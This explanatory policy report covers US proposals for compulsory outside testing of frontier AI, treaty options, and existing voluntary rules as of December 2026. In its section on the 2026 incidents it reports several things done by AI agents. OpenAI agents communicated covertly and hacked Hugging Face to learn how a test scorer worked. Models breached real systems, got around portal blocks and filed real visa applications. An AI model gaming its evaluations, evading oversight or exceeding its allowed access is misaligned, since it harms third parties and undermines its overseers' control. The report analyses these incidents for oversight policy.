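# Independent federal AI testing and an international AI treaty: the proposals, existing rules and the problem of enforcement

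## What is being proposed, and where matters stand

Members of the US Congress are discussing independent testing of artificial intelligence (AI), which would legally require developers of the most capable AI systems to let outsiders examine those systems and the precautions around them. The outsiders might be government testers or private firms with a government licence. An international AI treaty would instead place duties on states, which would promise one another to limit or supervise the development of such systems within their own borders. US federal law does not currently require outside testing, and President Donald Trump opposes international regulation of AI.

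Pressure for rules grew during 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), advocacy groups, technical experts and some heads of AI companies are urging Congress to intervene, and several bills are in circulation, but Congress has not agreed on which core ideas belong in a final law.

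### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. A model that led the field two years ago may also be unremarkable today. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models therefore need a dividing line that developers can check, and they usually choose training compute.

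Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's numerical parameters, its weights, in a very long series of small steps. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. (Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which is a measure of a machine's speed. The laws count the total.)

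A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would introduce licensed private assessors, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the first training run and later modification of the model. The text of 22 July prints the figure as "10✖26", which is literally 260, but the drafters plainly meant the power of ten. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. A developer with 100,000 such chips running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach it in 29 days.

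A compute threshold lets a developer work out before training starts whether the rule will apply, but it measures the amount of computation, which is only a proxy for danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by capability, including any system whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition is closer to the risk, but a developer learns whether its system qualifies only after testing, and the standard changes whenever a rival releases something better. As training methods improve, developers can also reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is an argument for lowering a compute threshold over time. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the responsible official raise the threshold by regulation but gives no power to lower it.

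A bill can also use training costs and revenue to define which systems it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

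### Four activities that go by the name of testing

The most common activity is the developer's own evaluation. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. For instance, a developer might give a model a set of practice computer networks and count how many it breaks into. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, and largely decides what to publish. It has better access to the model than anyone else, but it also has a release date to meet. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and to how hard it is for any firm to foresee the risks of its own product.

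Large developers also write safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer followed its framework, while an adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether its safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says. Suppose a framework promises one round of tests for help with biological weapons before each release, and the developer carries it out. A compliance auditor would pass the developer, but an adequacy assessor could object that one round is too few or that the tests were too easy.

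The FRONTIER Act, in its July text, provides for two kinds of outside review. An auditor would report each year on whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), would also judge whether the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its handling of detected risks together provide an acceptable level of protection against catastrophe. The bill defines "acceptable" as a level at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Judging this is much harder than judging whether a company followed its framework, and two competent assessors could reach different conclusions.

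Pre-release review by government differs in timing as well as in who does it, because officials must examine a model, or at least have time to, before the developer releases it. An adequacy assessor reporting every six months, the minimum frequency in the July bill, could deliver a report after a model was already public. The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan House bill of November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days with a model before release, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already examine models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the two bodies found and the developers then fixed.

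Proposals use terms loosely, so their labels are a poor guide to their content. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" for a review that both checks a company's claims and judges its practices against outside standards, so the term covers compliance and adequacy. In the FRONTIER Act, "assessment" means only an adequacy assessment.

### Independent of whom?

An examiner can be independent of the developer, of the AI industry as a whole, or of the government in power. A proposal may guarantee one of these kinds of independence without guaranteeing the others.

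The requirement that auditors be independent of the developer is familiar from financial auditing. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer and its compliance auditor may hold no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a ban on result-dependent fees is enough, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. They urge a move towards paying auditors in ways that don't depend directly on the companies being audited.

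Independence from the industry is a stricter standard than independence from a single developer. An audit firm with no stake in one developer may earn most of its income from that developer's competitors or employ people who own shares in them. The July bill would therefore require an applicant for an assessor's licence to show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". But many of the people who understand frontier models best hold equity in the companies that make them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from holding equity in the company under audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

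Independence from the government of the day receives less attention. A government tester does not depend on AI companies' fees, but works for an administration that may want a domestic champion's model released quickly or a critic's model held back. Private assessors face the same problem if they need a government licence to operate. Under the July text, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would grant and revoke the licences. The conflict-of-interest rules required in that part of the bill concern assessors' ties to industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free from "commercial or political influence", but freedom from political influence is harder to write into a statute that relies on a government department to run the scheme.

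### Treaty, declaration, pledge

A treaty is an agreement between states that international law obliges them to keep. It binds only the states that consent to it, and it applies to companies through the domestic law that each state uses to carry it out. If one party commits a serious breach, others may be entitled to suspend their own obligations, but no world police force can compel a state to comply. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present approve it. Presidents also make binding executive agreements without that vote.

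A political declaration is a statement that governments endorse without intending to create legal obligations. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged serious risks from frontier AI. A government that ignores a declaration breaks no law, though it may lose credibility abroad.

The current American example of a voluntary company pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of leading AI and technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official term for AI in general, not for artificial superintelligence, which means hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most intellectual tasks.) On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*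 (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the pledge easier to check, but they carry no legal penalty. The phrase "to monitor model safety" also leaves open whether the auditor would check compliance, judge adequacy or test the models directly.

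Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed legislation that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Congress could enforce such a ban on companies within American jurisdiction, but a laboratory in China would remain under Chinese law unless China agreed to a matching restriction.

### The position in December 2026

Federal law does not yet require audits or pre-release evaluations, according to a summary of *United States*, Tam's guide for businesses. At the state level, California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail California's approach, which leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

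In the week to 4 December, members of Congress put forward three more ambitious texts: the MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private assessors. None of the three would displace stricter state laws. When federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption, and a federal law that overrides only weaker state rules is called a floor. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in areas such as third-party audits, Broadband Breakfast reported. The revision reverses that approach,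 and has left the bill without its Republican co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, at least for now.

Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to revive them. Representative Ted Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then, but it is still in committee.

The next Congress will have different leaders because Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Counts in late November gave them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. A recount in Minnesota, completed on 3 December, raised their House total to 260, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats will be decided in runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both.

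A majority of this size can choose which bills reach the floor, but it cannot make law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) notes. Trump can then veto any bill that passes. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since suggested he might work with Democrats on healthcare. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which on present numbers would require 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A treaty would also need 67 Senate votes if all senators were present, and a president willing to ratify it. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as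 Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

Democrats have not settled their own plans either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. It remains unclear what the testing bills and the treaty proposals would add to existing rules, and whether anyone could enforce them.

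## The case for and against compulsory outside testing

Developers already test their own models, and several voluntarily let outsiders test them too. Anyone who wants Congress to make outside testing compulsory has to show why voluntary testing isn't enough. The usual argument has four premises. A developer would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe that its model caused. It judges the safety of its own product while competing with other developers. It can withdraw any safety promise it made voluntarily. And outsiders cannot check its claims unless it gives them access. If all this is true, the public depends on the restraint of companies that have reasons to neglect safety, and only a law can guarantee independent testing. The argument also depends on outside testers catching dangers that developers miss, and the evidence on that from the incidents of 2026 is mixed.

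### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Economists call a cost that falls on bystanders an externality. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $5 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. If $1 billion of further safety work would remove the risk, society would benefit from the work, but the shareholders would expect to lose money on it.

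Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company poorly when the company could not pay for the full harm or when the victims might never sue. He also gave reasons to prefer lawsuits to regulation, chiefly that companies often understand their own risks better than officials do.

Smaller accidents do hurt developers somewhat. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs and locked away the model mainly responsible. Such losses encourage caution, but they don't reflect the harm to everyone else. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so this premise rests more on arithmetic and legal theory than on experience.

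### The incidents of 2026

The best first-hand numbers on the Hugging Face breach come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that they could not complete honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during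 the incident came from those 198. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data without any human directing them to do so.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had left the connection open. Anthropic had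 reached two of the victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Irregular was also involved in a similar incident that Meta disclosed earlier. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but decided not to tell the public, reasoning that no damage had occurred, and that it confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

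The Australian case is mostly about delay. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox for tips from the public. That was 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

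Australian officials also lost time. Agency staff opened OpenAI's email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

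According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

### How well developers judged their own systems

OpenAI had warnings from late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal system. OpenAI's security staff investigated the next day, closed the gaps they found and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the people in charge of that response did not know what the other team had seen. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's technical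 report as a record of signs that the company had missed or failed to act on.

This supports the claim that developers are unreliable judges of their own systems, but it is weaker evidence that competition makes them so. OpenAI says that information never reached the right people, and nothing in its account or METR's suggests that a manager suppressed a warning to protect a release date. Google's silence fits that premise better. Google judged that an intrusion by its own product, Gemini, had done no harm, and gave that as its reason for not publishing. It compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which organisations invite researchers to find and report security weaknesses, but nobody had invited Gemini to do so.

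### Would outside testing have caught them?

A pre-release review would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity, so that model would not have been reviewed. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers might have noticed a tendency in that model to cheat on impossible tasks, but they would have been less likely to reproduce what happened when hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries.

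An outsider with a continuing right to inspect internal work would have had a better chance of detecting the problem. Signs of it existed for about six weeks before the attack, and an examiner who asked to see every case of unauthorised internet access might have connected them. This is not certain, because OpenAI's own security staff looked directly at the affected system in early July and still misjudged what was happening.

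The breaches in the Anthropic and Google cases began in outside tests, and more tests of the same kind would have created more opportunities for the same mistake. Checking the test environment could have caught the fault, and Anthropic says that either side could have verified the internet settings beforehand or monitored the runs live. A law that compels developers to use outside testers would therefore have to hold the testers to security standards too. Thieves also target testers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

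A release test would not have stopped the Medicare breach, which came from another internal evaluation, but a legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the silence afterwards. OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, six days after it emailed the Australian agency. It released six incident reports with the framework, none of them about the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework assigns cases affecting third parties to a "Slow Track". Together, the incidents make a stronger case for outside scrutiny of models in internal use, and for compulsory reporting, than for testing just before release.

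### Promises that a company can take back

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that keep building the same technology, so the world may be no safer for its restraint.

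Even if that reasoning is sincere, it counts against relying on pledges. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are close, which is when the new condition releases Anthropic from stopping. A rule binding every American developer would remove much of the reason for dropping the pledge, but not the part that concerns competitors in China. Anthropic has since asked Congress to require independent testing, which is consistent with a willingness to accept a restraint if its rivals must accept it too.

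In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball make the broader charge that, within two years, all three of the top developers dropped or sidestepped safety promises they had made. They do not list the cases, so the Anthropic example remains the main evidence. On the other side, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, though no law required it to.

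### What outsiders can see without a right of access

The 2026 breaches are the best evidence for this premise. Two of the three victims in Anthropic's case knew nothing until the company told them, and Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned of its breach from OpenAI. If people cannot tell what an agent has done in their own systems, an academic or a journalist is unlikely to find out.

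METR's access to OpenAI shows both what a voluntary arrangement can achieve and its limits. Three investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them about 1,300 full transcripts of agents at work, including their written reasoning. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It relied on AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable", to read most of the material.

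OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt adds that the inquiry did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

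A footnote in the METR report is perhaps the best evidence for compulsion. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. A tester with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about whether its wording might affect future invitations. But a company under legal duty may hand over only what the law requires, whereas OpenAI voluntarily gave METR extra data when asked.

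### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, useful technologies that governments regulate because they can cause mass harm. Advocates of licensing also point to nuclear power. These comparisons show that governments commonly make approval compulsory, but they are less help in deciding what an AI examiner should do.

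The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of airliner before an American manufacturer can deliver it, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Engineers have to show that each failure that could bring the aircraft down is extremely improbable, which by convention means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They can calculate this because an airliner has a single purpose, the industry has spent decades studying how its parts fail, and its design stays fixed until someone seeks approval for a change. Nobody knows how to calculate a comparable failure rate for a general-purpose AI model, which has no fixed set of uses and which users connect to new tools after release.

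Aviation also offers a warning about letting companies check their own products. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Drug companies run the trials of their medicines, usually in three phases with growing numbers of patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the results. The FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, which is close to the standard in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Researchers can answer that question because the use is specific. They can compare patients who took a blood-pressure drug with patients who did not, for example. No trial could cover everything that people do with a frontier model, and an average over ordinary users would hide the feared harms, which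 would come from a rare malicious user or a rare malfunction. AI developers also replace their models within months, while a medicine may take a decade to develop and then stay in use for several decades.

A nuclear company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both to build a reactor and to run it, and the commission keeps resident inspectors at the plants. This kind of oversight comes closest to fitting the 2026 incidents, in which the danger arose inside the developer's operations before any release. But engineers can model how a reactor overheats, and they have no equivalent way to predict what a new AI system will do. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them and run the model elsewhere, whereas a reactor stays where it was built.

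Opponents of licensing can also cite the nuclear example, since American utilities have brought only three new reactors into service since 2000. Economists disagree about how much the regulator is responsible for this.

### Objections and replies

Resistance to federal AI rules comes from several camps. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

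The Trump administration has objected to the delay and cost of compulsory testing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy, and the president's order of 2 June 2026 expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Delay can do harm as well as lose money, for instance when a model that finds software flaws reaches defenders late. Supporters of compulsory review reply that a statute can limit the wait. Under the American AI Security Act, the House bill for review by the National Security Agency, the government would have 30 days and could extend the review by another 30, MeriTalk reports, and a developer could go ahead if officials missed the deadline. Sixty days is still a noticeable part of the time a model spends at the frontier. The METR inquiry suggests that outside work is cheap by a frontier developer's standards,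 but skilled people are harder to find. The bill's co-sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, says that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the entrenchment objection in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), arguing that heads of large AI companies stood to profit from rules that would shield them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Lawyers, auditors and test staff would take up a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's own proposal would apply only to developers that exceed a compute threshold and have more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. That would protect start-ups while they are small, but a challenger would face the full cost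 just as it became a serious rival. Anthropic's support for such rules is little evidence either way, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also a good idea.

Critics of regulation also worry more generally about capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI is vulnerable to this because the companies hold so much of the expertise, and the 737 MAX shows how delegation can go wrong even under an experienced agency. ARI would have the government examine AI systems itself at first, because no mature market in private assessment exists, and gradually hand over work to private bodies it has approved. Officials would keep the power to act if those bodies failed. This would make testers less dependent on developers, but it would do nothing about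 officials who hope for a job in the industry. It would also give more power to the government of the day.

That power worries both supporters and opponents of compulsory testing. ARI, a supporter, insists that penalties must not depend on "political whims". Quartz reported that the administration moved to put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An administration with the legal power to block models could use it to punish a company in the same way and call it a safety decision.

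The reply is that presidents can already apply this pressure. In June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI calls a "de facto" licensing scheme. ARI wants a statute with clear standards and a defined procedure instead. Written criteria would give a company grounds to challenge a decision in court, which an informal request does not. The reply is persuasive only if the statute is narrow and judges are willing to examine national security claims. A loosely drafted statute would make the pressure the administration used in June lawful and permanent.

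Some critics would rely on liability law instead. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed strengthening it with strict liability for dangerous AI development and punitive damages after smaller accidents to reflect the catastrophe that might have followed. This would bring developers' incentives closer to the public interest without requiring official approval. But somebody has to know about the accident and sue. The organisations whose systems Claude entered could not have sued over breaches they had not noticed. Liability and testing can also work together, and ARI would not let developers use compliance with federal rules as a defence against lawsuits.

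The administration prefers voluntary testing. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These five companies include most of the leading American developers, and officials can start testing under the agreements without waiting for Congress. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight. A developer could stop taking part without breaking any law. The announcement also later disappeared from the department's website.

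## Existing rules in the United States

The federal rules for companies that train frontier models in the United States are voluntary, and consist of a set of testing agreements, an executive order and a pledge. The binding rules come from the states, and mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. For the past year the Trump administration has tried to hold back the state rules without a federal statute to replace them.

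### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the companies supply versions with few or no guardrails, which are the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

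The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. A group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) runs them, drawing on the National Security Agency (NSA) and several departments, including Defense and Energy. When the government announced the May agreements, it did not disclose their terms, the tests TRAINS would use or any controls that might follow a bad result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the testers have with a model, or whether its developer has promised to fix any problems the testers find.

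The public also learns less about the results now. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. Two former officials also said that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre's staff, who were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

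### The order of 2 June 2026

In May, officials were considering an executive order that would have required government approval before AI models could be released, but Trump signed a much milder one. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed order calls for up to 30 days of access to new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

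Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a procedure for giving the government early access to some AI models. Officials first develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure use a powerful model for defence before it becomes more widely available.

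The scheme's coverage depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it, though CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreements. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with selected partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no separate review just before that release, by which time the developer may have changed the model.

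The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises the developer's position as "may—but are not required to". Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so an agency cannot cite the section as its authority for creating one. Congress could still create one by statute, and agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws.

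Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train for the tests. But the government could publish the procedure, time limits and developers' rights without revealing the tests.

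### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, calls for companies to check themselves and to hire others to check them. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft had agreed to CAISI testing in May.

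Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that an outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The auditor and the internal team both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

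"As intended" is a weak standard if the intention is the company's own. Suppose a company designs an alarm to alert its staff within a week when an agent reaches the internet without permission. An auditor could pass the alarm for meeting this target, even though a week is far too long. The accord is therefore closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, though its wording is loose enough to let a demanding auditor go further. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document leaves open the possibility of writing its measures into law later.

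In American corporate practice, the independent directors on a board committee are usually people who are not executives and have no significant business ties to the company. They may be more willing than managers to delay a product, but they generally owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

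*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies also agreed at their 3 December meeting with officials to have the internal teams in place by the end of the year. A month earlier, the Associated Press had noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies carried out the accord.

### The Super Intelligence Force

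Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

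Some of the task force's leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. But a president cannot create new legal duties for companies by appointing officials to a task force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic author of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

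In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but it found the real one when the copy failed to load. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

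The guidance that followed was voluntary, despite the stern language. At its first formal meeting, the Force asked Michael to design a process for companies to report breaches and hacks to federal officials. The next day, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the guidance, which covers practices for handling incidents during training. By 12 November, Michael had reported progress on national standards for incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

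Under its reported charter, the Force is also meant to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report to Trump is due after 120 days, which would be in February 2027.

### What happens if a company declines

A developer can refuse CAISI access, skip the 30-day window, stay out of the accord and still release its model. None of these choices carries a fine. Lying about taking part would be riskier than openly refusing, because the FTC can sue businesses that deceive consumers. For example, the agency might have a case against a signatory that advertised an outside audit that never took place.

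The government has other ways to press developers to accept testing. It is a large customer, and during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred the company from federal contracts, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The dispute, which went to federal court, was not about testing, but any developer deciding whether to refuse government testers would have it in mind.

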